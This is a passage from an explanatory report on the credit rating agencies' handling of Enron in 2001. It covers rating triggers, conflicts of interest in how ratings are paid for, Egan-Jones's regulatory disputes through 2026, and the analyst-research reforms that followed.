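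### The calls from Robert Rubin and others

Robert Rubin drew the most attention of anyone involved in the calls because he had been President Clinton's Treasury Secretary and was then a senior executive at Citigroup. In March 2002, Diaz said he believed Moody's had received calls from Rubin and from Richard Grasso, the head of the New York Stock Exchange. He said nothing came of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them*. Fox News' *credit rating agencies enron misled us* reported that, according to a Citigroup spokeswoman, the bank's bankers might have tried to include Rubin in a call but he was never connected.

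Rutherfurd later supported Citigroup's version. He remembered that the person connecting Carpenter's call had also announced Rubin, then said Rubin was unavailable. Grasso left a message, but Moody's had decided the rating by the time Rutherfurd called back.

At Carpenter's request, Rubin called Peter Fisher, the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, at about 2.30 that afternoon. Both men told the Senate staff that Rubin introduced his suggestion as probably a bad idea and that Fisher rejected it. Rubin remembered suggesting that Fisher ask the agencies to wait while the banks decided whether to put in more money, but Fisher remembered a suggestion that he encourage the agencies to specify what could prevent a downgrade before they acted. Asking for a delay is closer to asking for a favour, while asking for conditions resembles an ordinary appeal. Either way, the call was unnecessary,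 because Moody's was already meeting with the bankers and telling them what it needed.

Fisher had been following Enron for the Treasury and spoken to Whalley about eight times in late October and November. He had concluded that Enron's collapse would not endanger the wider markets. Carpenter and Rubin thought it might, but neither had a technical analysis to support that view, which Carpenter called "common sense".

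Fisher wrote a memo about the call the same day, so it is better evidence than anyone's memory a year later. According to the memo, Rubin also said that another public official had already declined to contact the agency. Neither man could later recall this remark or say who the official was. McDonough is the most likely candidate, since bankers had called him that day, but this is an inference.

The Senate staff found no improper pressure on Moody's and nothing illegal in the bankers' calls to officials. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Report clears ex-secretary of Treasury in Enron case* quoted the conclusion that "it does not appear that Rubin violated any laws". All three agencies said no government official had called them about Enron.

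The evidence for these findings is incomplete. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff did not interview Harrison, Lee or anyone at ChevronTexaco, although J.P. Morgan Chase's lawyers confirmed the report's account of what the bank's executives did. Memories and second-hand accounts can also be wrong. In their October 2002 report, the staff had relied on an account from Moody's lawyers and wrongly described Lee as a Citigroup official.

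The bankers' calls to Moody's affected the rating in one respect, because they led to the meeting where the terms began to change. But the new terms included some money and a somewhat firmer contract, which are legitimate reasons to think better of a borrower. The other agencies held no such meeting. Barone said S&P had discussed the merger only with Enron and Dynegy. Pellecchia said almost every major bank had called him at some point between October and December, as banks routinely did, but that none had pressed him about the rating.

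### What a junk rating would have cost

Enron had agreements that made large debts payable if its rating fell. The known ones were these:

| Debt | What made it payable | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Demand disclosed on 19 November | S&P's rating falling to BBB- | $690 million |
| Osprey trust | A junk rating from any of the three agencies, and a share price below a set level | $2,400 million |
| Marlin trust | The same two conditions | $915 million |
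| Total | | $4,005 million |

When S&P cut Enron to BBB- on 9 November, it triggered the $690 million demand without knowing that the clause existed. Neither S&P's analysts nor the other agencies had ever asked Enron whether it had rating triggers besides the ones they knew about, and they still did not ask once the demand became public. Enron told S&P that its current managers had not known about the obligation. That should have worried the analysts more than the amount did, because managers who had missed one debt of that size could have missed others.

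S&P had known about Osprey's two conditions for some time. Barone thought it sensible to combine them, because shares fall for many reasons and the rating condition ensured that only a real decline in Enron's finances would make the debt payable. Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the share price had already fallen below Osprey's threshold in May 2001. From then on, whether the $2.4 billion came due depended only on the rating, which the agencies themselves set. Barone replied that S&P still rated Enron three notches above junk at the time and saw no reason for alarm. By November, with the shares below $10, the price condition for Marlin had almost certainly been met too.

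Enron had some money to set against these debts. It had drawn $3 billion from its banks on 25 October. ChevronTexaco was to provide $1.5 billion through Dynegy when the merger agreement took effect, and J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup were providing $1 billion in secured loans. This total of $5.5 billion would have covered the $4 billion and left $1.5 billion if Enron had spent none of it. But Enron was using up cash quickly, and a junk rating would also have led its trading partners to demand collateral. ChevronTexaco had promised another $1 billion, but only after the merger closed.

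On 8 November the merger money had not yet arrived, so a junk rating would have done even more damage. Osprey and Marlin could have demanded $3.3 billion, and Dynegy could have withdrawn from the merger and withheld the $1.5 billion. For Enron, the difference between the lowest investment grade and the highest junk grade was therefore about $4.8 billion, not counting the bank loans, which had their own rating triggers.

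### How a rating can cause the default it predicts

A rating can change a borrower's ability to pay. Jonathan Macey told the senators that downgrades had become "self-fulfilling prophecies", because they made debts come due and because regulations made a downgraded bond worth less to many of its holders. A high rating could be self-fulfilling too. Senator Robert Bennett said that while Enron's rating stayed above the triggers, Enron could treat having to pay on its promises to the trusts as a remote possibility and tell investors that it would probably never have to.

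A high rating and a low rating can both prove correct. Suppose three companies each owe $500 million, due in a year. Each company's debt has a trigger that makes all of it payable at once if an agency rates the company junk, and nobody will lend to a company with that rating.

| | Cash today | Cash earned over the year | Result of a high rating | Result of a junk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $550 million | $100 million | Repays | Repays |
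| Company B | $200 million | $400 million | Repays | Defaults |
| Company C | $200 million | $100 million | Defaults | Defaults |

Company A can pay today, so a junk rating does not bankrupt it. Company C will have only $300 million by the end of the year, so it defaults even with a high rating. Company B will have $600 million if its lenders wait, but it can't find $500 million today. It repays if the agency gives it a high rating and defaults if the agency rates it junk, so either rating would prove accurate.

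The economist Gustavo Manso analysed this problem in *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (2013). In his model, a borrower pays more interest when its rating falls, and its owners stop paying once the company is no longer worth keeping in business. A lower rating therefore brings default closer, which may then justify the lower rating. Manso showed that several sets of ratings can be accurate for the same borrower. A small piece of bad news can then cause a drop of many notches or an immediate default, even if the agency cares only about accuracy. He argued that an agency should also consider how its rating affects the borrower's survival, and that where a lenient and a harsh rating would both be accurate, the lenient one does less damage.

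Manso also found that competition between agencies can lead to lower ratings and more defaults. Enron's contracts gave each agency unusual power because the rating triggers in Osprey and Marlin required a junk rating from only one agency. Two agencies that wanted to wait could not protect the company from a downgrade by the third.

Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits described a more useful side of the same process in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* (2006). A lender's best decision often depends on what it expects other lenders to do, because a loan to a company that everyone else is abandoning is a bad loan. If some large investors have to follow ratings by law or by their own rules, the others have good reason to do the same, and the rating coordinates their decisions. Boot and his colleagues thought the watch list helps because an agency can warn a company, watch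 whether it fixes the problem and keep the rating if it does.

The events of 8 November look a lot like this. Moody's said what was wrong with the merger, and Dynegy and the banks changed parts of the deal. But in the model the agency monitors the company's own efforts to improve, whereas here other companies were offering to rescue Enron. Moody's had to judge whether those companies would keep their word, which it knew little about.

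The theory can justify a lenient rating only for a borrower like Company B. From 9 November the agencies treated Enron as such a borrower, with the merger supplying the cash it lacked. However, Diaz later told the senators that Enron had been "rotting from inside", which sounds more like Company C. Manso's model assumes that the agency can observe how much cash a borrower generates, but Enron had hidden this. When an agency can't distinguish B from C, a lenient rating may save a sound company or attract new lenders to a hopeless one.

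Macey suggested taking ratings out of such contracts. A trigger could instead depend on the credit spread, the extra yield on a company's bonds over similar government bonds. A spread that grew from 2 percentage points to 9 would warn lenders without requiring any agency to act. This would relieve the agencies of responsibility for a company's collapse, but would not necessarily make the collapse less likely. Investors who feared the trigger would sell the bonds, which would widen the spread and set off the trigger. Steven Schwarcz added that spreads are reliable only for widely traded bonds, which excludes most privately sold debt.

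### Whether fear held the agencies back

All three agencies told the Senate staff that the merger was the only reason they kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November. They may also have wanted to avoid causing the bankruptcy.

None of the agencies' three witnesses admitted to such fear in oral testimony in March 2002, and Diaz denied it. He said that Moody's knew the consequences for Enron when it decided on a junk rating on 7 November, and that they "would not have stopped us". The suggestion of fear came from outside the agencies. Macey implied it when he compared Enron's triggers to a game of chicken, and Senator Joseph Lieberman supposed that anyone with so much power would be "hesitant to drop the boom".

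Moody's conduct supports Diaz. Its committee had made the decision, and Moore had told Enron to expect the announcement within hours. Enron believed him, since it postponed its merger announcement. Perry and Rutherfurd also refused when the heads of two major banking businesses urged them to consider the effect on the energy markets.

There is no comparable evidence for S&P and Fitch. Neither is known to have decided on a junk rating before 28 November, and both benefited from the better terms that Moody's had obtained. But both said publicly that Enron's rating would probably fall to junk without the merger. An agency mainly concerned about alarming Enron's trading partners would probably not have published that.

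Moody's actions in late November are harder to explain. According to Diaz, its analysts had concluded by Thanksgiving, 22 November, that the merger had become much less likely and that Enron deserved a junk rating. On 25 November, Enron reported that the banks and Dynegy would increase the new equity to $1 billion and that the banks were considering another $1 billion in credit. The next day Moody's received the terms, which contained far less equity than promised and a new rating trigger, and learned that the banks would not provide the credit. Its committee voted unanimously on 27 November to downgrade Enron to junk, and Moody's announced the decision the next day.

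The holiday and the new offer may account for most of the six days. Reluctance to bankrupt Enron could account for some of them, but that is an inference. Earlier in the month, Moody's had made a decision and telephoned by the next day.

The agencies' own explanation has a weakness too, because the merger had to be almost certain to justify an investment-grade rating. Barone put its chances at much better than 50/50, and Diaz called them high. If they were 90 percent, and Enron would almost certainly default without the merger, then Enron had roughly a 10 percent chance of defaulting within months. Diaz estimated that 16 to 20 percent of companies in the Ba category, the best grade of junk, default over ten years. Even on this optimistic assumption, Enron's risk of defaulting within months was at least half of a Ba company's risk over ten years.

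Bennett also pointed out that the merger had to go through, that it had to give Enron enough money to survive, and that the combined company had to be investment grade. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be only 73 percent.

The agencies therefore seem to have rated the outcome they thought most likely instead of weighing both outcomes. Fear could explain this, but so could habit, since Barone said S&P's practice was to take a probable merger into account. A grade that reflected a one-in-ten chance of default would have been junk, and before the terms changed on 8 November, a junk grade would have let Dynegy withdraw from the merger. So even an analyst who felt no fear had to consider how a downgrade would affect the merger when estimating whether Enron would pay its debts. This makes it almost impossible to separate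 fear of causing the collapse from an honest forecast of it.

### The argument for waiting and the harm of delay

Waiting had clear advantages on 8 November. An agency can issue a delayed downgrade a few days later, but it can't reverse a bankruptcy caused by a mistaken one. By waiting one day, Moody's obtained a firmer merger agreement and a promise of more money. If the merger had closed on those terms, Enron's bondholders would probably have fared much better than in a bankruptcy.

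The more than twenty asset management firms that Moody's consulted in early 2002, soon after Enron's collapse, still wanted stable ratings and a chance for companies to correct their problems. But they also asked for quicker reviews and more attention to accounting.

But investors who bought Enron's bonds while the agencies waited lost money. Macey testified that the bonds' price fell from $85 to $35 in the two weeks before the downgrade. Someone who bought at $85 had lost $50 by then, but the seller had avoided the same loss, so among people trading existing bonds, the delay mostly moved losses from sellers to buyers. The fall in price also suggests that many professional investors had stopped relying on the rating, so the people it misled were probably those least able to judge the bonds for themselves.

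The delay misled some shareholders as well, although a rating is not advice about shares. Someone who invested $1,000 in Enron at $8.41 a share on 8 November had $43 left on 29 November. A junk rating on 8 November would have warned off new buyers, but it would not have helped existing shareholders, because the price would have collapsed sooner.

Existing bondholders could lose too if Enron used the extra time to borrow against its assets. Suppose a failing company has assets worth $600 million and owes bondholders $1 billion. If it closes today, they recover 60 cents on the dollar. If it instead borrows $200 million from a bank, pledges assets as security and spends the money on staying open, the bank gets its $200 million back first and the bondholders share the remaining $400 million, or 40 cents on the dollar. When Moody's downgraded Enron on 28 November, it cited the growing amount of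 secured debt as a reason.

The argument for waiting weakened during November. On 8 November Moody's had new merger terms and a promise of new money. By 20 November, when S&P reaffirmed its rating, a $690 million debt had surprised Enron's managers and the company was running short of cash. Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency paid by investors, had downgraded Enron before its larger rivals did. On 21 November Fitch called Enron's condition "untenable" without the merger, but for another week it kept a rating that meant Enron had an adequate ability to pay its debts.

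## Egan-Jones and the question of who pays for a rating

Egan-Jones Ratings, a small agency founded in 1995, sold its ratings to investors by subscription. CFO magazine reported that the agency cut Enron to junk "a month before it collapsed", but gave no date. That would be around 2 November 2001 if the collapse means the bankruptcy, or 28 October if it means the failure of the Dynegy merger. Moody's, S&P and Fitch cut Enron to junk on 28 November, so Egan-Jones was probably 26 to 31 days ahead of them.

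A subscriber who sold Enron's bonds on this warning would have avoided the fall from $85 to $35 that Jonathan Macey described to the senators. Egan-Jones had 14 analysts, while its large rivals had hundreds. It also rated the telecommunications company WorldCom as junk for almost a year before WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. In a conference press release, Egan-Jones (2026) still claimed to have "rapidly gained credibility by flagging the failures of Enron and WorldCom".

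Egan-Jones cut Enron to junk after most of the bad news in October. Enron had already reported its loss, Andrew Fastow had left and the company had drawn $3 billion from its banks. Egan-Jones drew a harsher conclusion than the major agencies from much the same facts. It probably had less information than they did, because the Regulation FD exemption that let companies share nonpublic information with rating agencies covered only those that published their ratings, and Egan-Jones sold its ratings to subscribers.

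Egan-Jones may have been quicker because subscribers paid for its ratings, but its ratings also had fewer consequences than those of the large agencies. It was not an NRSRO, so regulators ignored its grades, and the known triggers in Enron's contracts referred only to the three large agencies. A mistaken junk rating from Moody's on 8 November could have cost Enron about $4.8 billion, while the same mistake by Egan-Jones would have embarrassed Egan-Jones. Enron's case alone is not enough to determine which of these differences made Egan-Jones quicker.

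Enron and WorldCom are also the two cases anyone promoting Egan-Jones would choose. A fair test would include the companies it rated junk that went on to pay their debts.

### Whether fees could buy a better rating

Bruce Jones, a managing director of Egan-Jones who had been a senior analyst at Moody's, argued against issuer-paid ratings in August 2001. He said Moody's charged the companies it rated, yet would "turn double cartwheels to insist that their constituency is the investor". The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs quoted him but were not persuaded, because borrowers had so few agencies to choose from.

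Moody's accounts support the staff's view. Ratings brought in about 85 percent of its $797 million revenue in 2001, or roughly $677 million. At the usual price, a company borrowing $500 million paid at most $150,000, about one part in 4,500 of that income. Enron's experience also supports the staff's view, because years of lobbying won it an upgrade of only one notch, from one agency.

However, a borrower that needs a rating may not need one from every agency, and if it can drop the harshest, it has some bargaining power. The staff's argument is strongest when there is almost no competition. Adding more issuer-paid agencies would weaken the argument, because borrowers could shop around more easily.

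Senator Richard Shelby raised a different conflict of interest at a hearing in February 2005 (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, *Examining the Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets*, 2006). The agencies also sold consulting and advisory services to companies they rated, much as auditors had sold consulting to the companies they audited. The staff's defence does not apply to these services, because a company can do without an agency's advice and may buy it partly to stay on good terms with the agency.

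Kathleen Corbet, the president of S&P, told the same hearing that there was "no evidence that the issuer-paid model undermines the objectivity of these ratings". She cited economists at the Federal Reserve Board and most of the witnesses in earlier inquiries. S&P had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but her critics had mostly pointed to a motive for bias without measuring the bias itself.

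### Partnoy's argument that agencies sell access

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999) that the agencies' main product was "regulatory licenses", not information. When the law lets a pension fund buy only bonds with an investment-grade rating from an NRSRO, the rating gives the borrower access to the fund's money, whether or not the fund learns anything from it.

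Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million. Without a rating it can sell bonds only to unregulated investors, who ask for 7.25 percent interest. With an investment-grade rating it can also sell to insurers and pension funds, and the rate falls to 7 percent. The rating saves the company $1.25 million a year, so it will pay $150,000 for it even if every buyer has already done its own analysis and learns nothing from the grade.

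This would explain how the agencies could be highly profitable without being very informative. Moody's had an operating income of $399 million in 2001, half its revenue. Macey cited a study that found ratings lagged a year behind the information in securities prices. Senator Fred Thompson said at the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in March 2002 that the agencies could "effectively collect a tax" from companies that issued debt.

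New rating firms had trouble getting the NRSRO designation that made ratings valuable. By 2005 there were about 150 rating firms in the world but only four NRSROs, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch had 95 percent of the market. Shelby called this a catch-22, since a firm needed the designation to compete nationally and needed a national reputation to get it.

High profits and a large market share do not prove Partnoy right, because a firm with a better product would have them too. The agencies may also have them because investors value a common scale for comparing thousands of bonds. But if Partnoy is right that an agency's power comes from regulation, the case for investor-paid ratings is weaker. An investor-paid agency that becomes an NRSRO can also sell regulatory access, and its subscribers may come to want a convenient grade more than an accurate one.

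### Schwarcz's argument from reputation

Steven Schwarcz told the senators that the agencies' concern for their reputation gave them enough reason to be diligent. He cited their long record of accurate ratings as proof.

Moody's figures show why this is a good argument against selling favours. Suppose Moody's inflated a rating to keep a $150,000 fee, and investors' discovery of this cost it 1 percent of one year's ratings revenue. It would lose about $6.8 million, or 45 times the fee. The favour would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were about 2 percent or less.

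But in Enron's case the agencies had checked too little, and concern for their reputation does much less to prevent that. The Senate staff saw no incentive for the agencies to catch the few companies that lie, because most are honest.

Suppose two agencies each rate 1,000 companies, of which 10 are lying about their debts. One agency believes every company. The other checks them all and catches half of the liars, but it also wrongly suspects 1 percent of the honest companies, which is about 10 of the 990. Neither agency makes any other mistakes.

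| | Believes every company | Checks every company |
|---|---|---|
| Liars it believes | 10 | 5 |
| Honest companies it wrongly suspects | 0 | 10 |
| Companies it judges correctly | 990 (99.0%) | 985 (98.5%) |

The agency that checks has the worse record because it sometimes suspects honest companies. Even if it never did, it would be right 99.5 percent of the time instead of 99 percent, and investors would need to follow many companies to notice the difference.

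Checking can still save lenders more than it costs. Suppose it costs $20,000 a company, or $20 million in all, and each liar would otherwise have borrowed another $200 million and repaid only $80 million. Catching five liars then saves lenders $120 million each time, or $600 million. But when issuers pay for ratings, the $20 million must come out of the agency's profits or from higher fees for the companies it rates, nearly all of which are honest and gain little from the checks. The agency will also face complaints from the 10 companies it wrongly suspects, which are paying customers too.

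An investor-paid agency doesn't have those 10 companies as customers, so it can offend them without losing their fees. But it has trouble collecting money from investors, because once a warning is out, those who never subscribed hear of it and sell as well. Photocopiers created the same problem for Moody's and S&P in the 1960s.

The example gives every mistake equal weight, but missing Enron brought the agencies Senate hearings and years of criticism, which missing a small borrower would not have done. Agencies therefore have some reason to check their largest clients with particular care. But the three agencies still had 95 percent of the market three years after the hearings, so they had lost little business despite the damage to their reputation.

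### Why investors could not easily sue

The threat of lawsuits could have made up for the weak incentive to check. Under a negligence standard, a court would ask whether the agency had taken reasonable care, so it would benefit from checking even in years when it found nothing. But two legal protections largely removed that threat.

The first was SEC Rule 436. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue experts who consented to the use of their work in a company's securities offering documents if that work is misleading. From 1982 the rule let companies quote an NRSRO's rating without its consent, so the agency was not liable under Section 11. Agencies without NRSRO status had to consent and accept the liability. The rule protected the three large agencies and put rivals such as Egan-Jones at a disadvantage.

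The agencies also claimed the protection that the First Amendment gives to free speech. Fitch's general counsel called a rating "the world's shortest editorial", and several courts more or less agreed:

- A Colorado school district chose another agency to rate its bonds, and Moody's then published a low rating that the district had not asked for. The district said it had to reprice the bonds at a cost of more than $750,000. It sued Moody's and lost.
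- Orange County in California sued S&P over its ratings of the county's bonds. The court held that the county had to prove actual malice, meaning that S&P knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true.
- A court refused to make S&P hand over records of its conversations with Delta Air Lines, because S&P had gathered the information as a journalist would.

Actual malice is a poor standard for encouraging diligence because carelessness alone does not meet it. An analyst who never read Enron's proxy statement did not know what it said about Fastow. The Senate staff also thought a rating was unlike a newspaper editorial, since hundreds of laws and regulations relied on ratings.

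SEC supervision was a weak substitute for lawsuits. The SEC examined the rating agencies about every five years, under a law for investment advisers that the agencies said did not apply to them, and had never taken enforcement action over their ratings. Congress and the SEC changed some of these rules after 2006.

### What economists found when they compared ratings

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) came closest to isolating the effect of fees. It compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so for about four years issuers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for S&P's.

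While investors paid S&P for its ratings, those ratings were lower than Moody's. They rose after S&P began charging bond issuers instead, and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds on which it had more reason to be lenient, either because it could expect larger fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

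This is good evidence that issuers' fees raised S&P's ratings, and it contradicts what Corbet told the Senate. It is weaker evidence that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. It also concerns one agency's change of policy in the 1970s, when bonds were simpler and S&P was catching up with a competitor that already charged issuers.

In *Differential Properties in the Ratings of Certified Versus Non-Certified Bond-Rating Agencies*, Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006) compared Moody's with Egan-Jones, which did not yet have NRSRO status. They found that Egan-Jones generally changed its ratings sooner, so its speed on Enron was not just luck. They attributed the difference to how people used the ratings. Egan-Jones's subscribers wanted help choosing investments, while regulations and loan contracts relied on Moody's, which had reason to be more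 cautious. Since the two agencies differed in both who paid them and their legal status, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which, like Egan-Jones, was paid by subscribers. Moody's was slower to recognise that a company might default, but its ratings were more stable. Stability has some value to a fund that must sell any bond rated as junk. If an agency cuts a bond to junk in March and restores it in June, the fund sells at a low price and then pays more to buy the bond back.

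Rapid Ratings also used a different method, a statistical model based on companies' financial statements. Some of its speed may have come from the model, and an issuer-paid agency could have gained that speed by using one too. Such a model would have been no better than Moody's at finding debts that Enron left out of its statements.

Subscriber-paid ratings may help investors who never subscribe. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. After coverage began, S&P's ratings reflected credit risk more closely, and investors learned more from its rating changes. Xia attributed this to S&P worrying more about its reputation when investors could compare its ratings with a second opinion. This partly supports Schwarcz, because concern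 for reputation seems to improve ratings more when someone makes an agency's mistakes visible.

However, Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. If its subscribers asked about companies that were becoming riskier, S&P may have been watching those companies more closely anyway. An average improvement can also include bad exceptions such as Enron, which S&P kept at investment grade for about four weeks after Egan-Jones had stopped doing so.

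Fees probably push issuer-paid ratings upward, though in the 1970s the effect was largest where S&P had the most to gain. It is less certain that fees made the large agencies slow to downgrade Enron, because the regulations and contracts that depended on their ratings gave them another reason to wait.

### Investors who want a high rating

Investors do not always want a bond's rating to be accurate. A prospective buyer does, but a fund that already owns the bond may have to sell it after a downgrade, and a short seller profits if the price falls. A rating agency that sells subscriptions to thousands of investors can ignore most of these interests, but one that depends on a few large subscribers may not be able to.

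Insurance companies have a particular reason to prefer high ratings, because regulators let them hold less capital against possible losses on better-rated assets. If the requirement is 1.5 percent for a BBB loan and 5 percent for a BB loan, an insurer with a $100 million loan must set aside $1.5 million at the higher rating and $5 million at the lower. The insurer bears the loss if the borrower defaults, but in the meantime the higher rating frees $3.5 million.

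This became relevant to Egan-Jones as it moved into private credit, the loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies instead of buying their bonds on a public market. Egan-Jones (2026) said in March that its ratings were paid for primarily by investors, "thereby assuring independence". But its website described its private clients as banks, asset managers and other institutions "seeking to raise capital". An asset manager can be on both sides of a transaction, because it may arrange a loan, invest in it and sell parts of it to others.

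Egan-Jones became an NRSRO in December 2007, and a year later the SEC let it also rate asset-backed and government securities. Courthouse News reported that the SEC later accused the firm and its owner, Sean Egan, of falsely claiming 150 asset-backed ratings and 50 government ratings in the application for those classes. In January 2013 the SEC revoked the firm's registration in both classes and allowed it to reapply after 18 months. No agency had lost the status before, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*.

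That case concerned the firm's honesty towards its regulator and did not show that its ratings were wrong. A second case, in 2022, was more relevant to the question of who pays. An SEC rule forbids an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC found that Egan-Jones had wilfully broken this rule, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the finding. The SEC noted that Egan had been both the firm's only shareholder and the head of its ratings group. He therefore supervised the ratings of clients he profited from keeping.

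Egan-Jones ran into the same rule again in late 2025, when an insurer asked for so many ratings that its fees would exceed the limit. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption, describing the insurer's request as unusual and unlikely to recur. The SEC (2026) refused in March because a client paying that much could have substantial influence over Egan-Jones. It was also concerned that Egan-Jones typically gave its private ratings only to the client who had ordered them, so outsiders could not check them for mistakes.

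Such dependence is a common problem for small agencies. In 2008 the SEC gave temporary exemptions from the 10 percent rule to two other newcomers, LACE Financial and Realpoint. Both had relied on subscribers. After changes of ownership, their successors moved towards charging issuers and said the rule made it hard to compete with the large agencies. An agency paid by a handful of investors can be less independent than Moody's, which earned so much from so many borrowers that no ordinary bond issue mattered to it.

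### The private ratings of 2025 and 2026

Egan-Jones rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026) put the figures at over 3,200 ratings and about 25 analysts. Each analyst would therefore have produced about 130 to 150 ratings in a year, or more than one every two working days, whereas analysts at the large agencies in 2001 covered perhaps 10 to 30 companies each. Some private deals may be simple or similar to one another, but this pace leaves little time for the kind of checking that the large agencies neglected at Enron.

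When Egan-Jones applied to rate asset-backed and government securities again, the SEC (2026) questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". It also questioned the certifications from investors that the firm had submitted. The SEC declined the application on 12 August. Egan-Jones (2026) confirmed the decision the next day and said it expected to be able to address any concerns.

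More serious claims remain unproven. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that SEC enforcement lawyers were investigating whether commercial interests had improperly influenced the firm's ratings. Michael Brawer, its former chief risk officer, alleged that analysts were pressured to change ratings to win clients. He sued the firm, saying it had fired him for trying to take his concerns to regulators. Egan-Jones denied his allegations, and Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025) reported that he was starting a competing agency.

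Broader evidence suggests that private ratings are too generous. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) describes how US insurance regulators found that different agencies' average ratings were inconsistent. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported research that found a systematic bias. Both cover the whole market, so they don't show how Egan-Jones's ratings compare with its rivals'. Agencies also have reasons to attack each other's work. In 2025 Kroll, one of those rivals, accused Fitch of relying on a withdrawn study to cast doubt on Kroll's ratings, according to a *Financial Times* article reprinted in a submission to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

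Some investors began to distance themselves from Egan-Jones. The investment firm KKR said that less than 1 percent of the assets of its insurer, Global Atlantic, had a rating only from Egan-Jones, according to Bloomberg Law's *KKR Says Its Insurer Global Atlantic Rarely Uses Egan-Jones* (2025). KKR made the statement five days after the press reported the SEC's investigation. Schwarcz would expect clients to avoid an agency whose reputation had suffered, but few outsiders could see the private ratings, so investors had to judge the agency largely by news about its regulator.

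## The reforms of 2002 to 2010 and their measured effects

From 2002 to 2010, Congress and US regulators changed many of the conditions under which analysts and rating agencies had judged Enron. Each change allows a rough test of one explanation for why they misjudged the company. For example, if pressure from bankers had made analysts too optimistic, they should have become less optimistic once bankers lost power over them. The tests are rough because the first rules came during a long fall in share prices and a run of scandals, either of which could have made analysts more cautious.

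### The rules that separated analysts from bankers

In May 2002 the SEC approved new share research rules from NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, the two bodies through which brokerage firms regulated themselves. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports. Firms could not offer favourable research to win banking business, or pay an analyst for a particular banking deal. Analysts also had to disclose their conflicts of interest prominently in reports and public appearances, according to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review of the reforms by Congress's audit office.

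Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and WorldCom failed. Section 501 required further rules on analysts' conflicts of interest, which the SEC approved a year later. The rules barred analysts from joining bankers in pitches to clients, and barred firms from retaliating against analysts who published unfavourable research on a banking client. In February 2003 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring analysts to certify that their reports reflected their own views. Merrill's internet analysts had published ratings that contradicted their private opinions.

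The ban on retaliation might have protected an analyst in John Olson's position at Merrill, but it would not have covered Daniel Scotto, the bond analyst at BNP Paribas, because it applied only to research on shares. In 2007 NASD and the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm merged into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which later adopted a separate rule for bond research.

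The research settlement of April 2003 covered fewer firms but required more of them. Ten large banks signed it, and two more accepted nearly the same terms in 2004. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists all twelve, including Merrill and the employers of the four analysts who had testified about Enron. But the regulators' evidence came mostly from research on companies other than Enron. The SEC's complaint against Merrill concerned its research on seven internet companies, according to a case summary from NYU Law.

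The banks paid more than $1.4 billion, which included penalties, compensation for investors, funding for investor education and $432.5 million for independent research. Each bank had to offer its customers reports from at least three outside research firms for five years. This requirement ended for most of the banks in July 2009.

The banks also had to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments. Bankers lost any say in what analysts were paid or which companies they covered, and could speak to analysts only in specified circumstances.

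An analyst's bonus could still depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from banking. The analysts who had covered Enron described their own bonuses this way. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?* reported other complaints, including that regulators had fined only two analysts and that the banks had not admitted guilt. John Coffee, the Columbia law professor, called the settlement an "uneasy compromise".

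### Fewer "buy" ratings

Analysts issued far fewer "buy" ratings after the reforms, but the decline had started before them. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, examined recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. At one point in the late 1990s boom, buys outnumbered sells by 35 to 1. By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1.

The share of buys had been falling since mid-2000, almost two years before the SEC approved the first rules, so the end of the boom must account for some of the change. The ratio of buys to sells probably fell later. In the Senate staff's figures for 2001, about two-thirds of recommendations were still buys and less than two percent were sells, a ratio of at least 33 to 1. If the two sets of figures are comparable, fewer buys alone cannot explain the drop to 3 to 1, because with sells still at 2 percent, buys would have had to fall to 6 percent.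 Analysts must have begun to issue sells in large numbers in 2002 or early 2003.

During those eighteen months, Eliot Spitzer published Merrill's emails, WorldCom collapsed and share prices kept falling. The new rules also made firms publish how their ratings divided into buys, holds and sells. A firm that had to report 70 percent buys and 1 percent sells had a reason to issue more sell ratings, whatever its analysts thought of the stocks.

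Comparisons between firms are more convincing than comparisons over time, because all the firms faced the same market. Barber and his colleagues found that after the 2002 rules, buy recommendations fell more sharply at the banks in the settlement than at other firms. But these banks were also the ones under investigation, and embarrassment may have influenced them as much as the rules did. The study also ended two months after the settlement, too soon to measure the effect of its terms.

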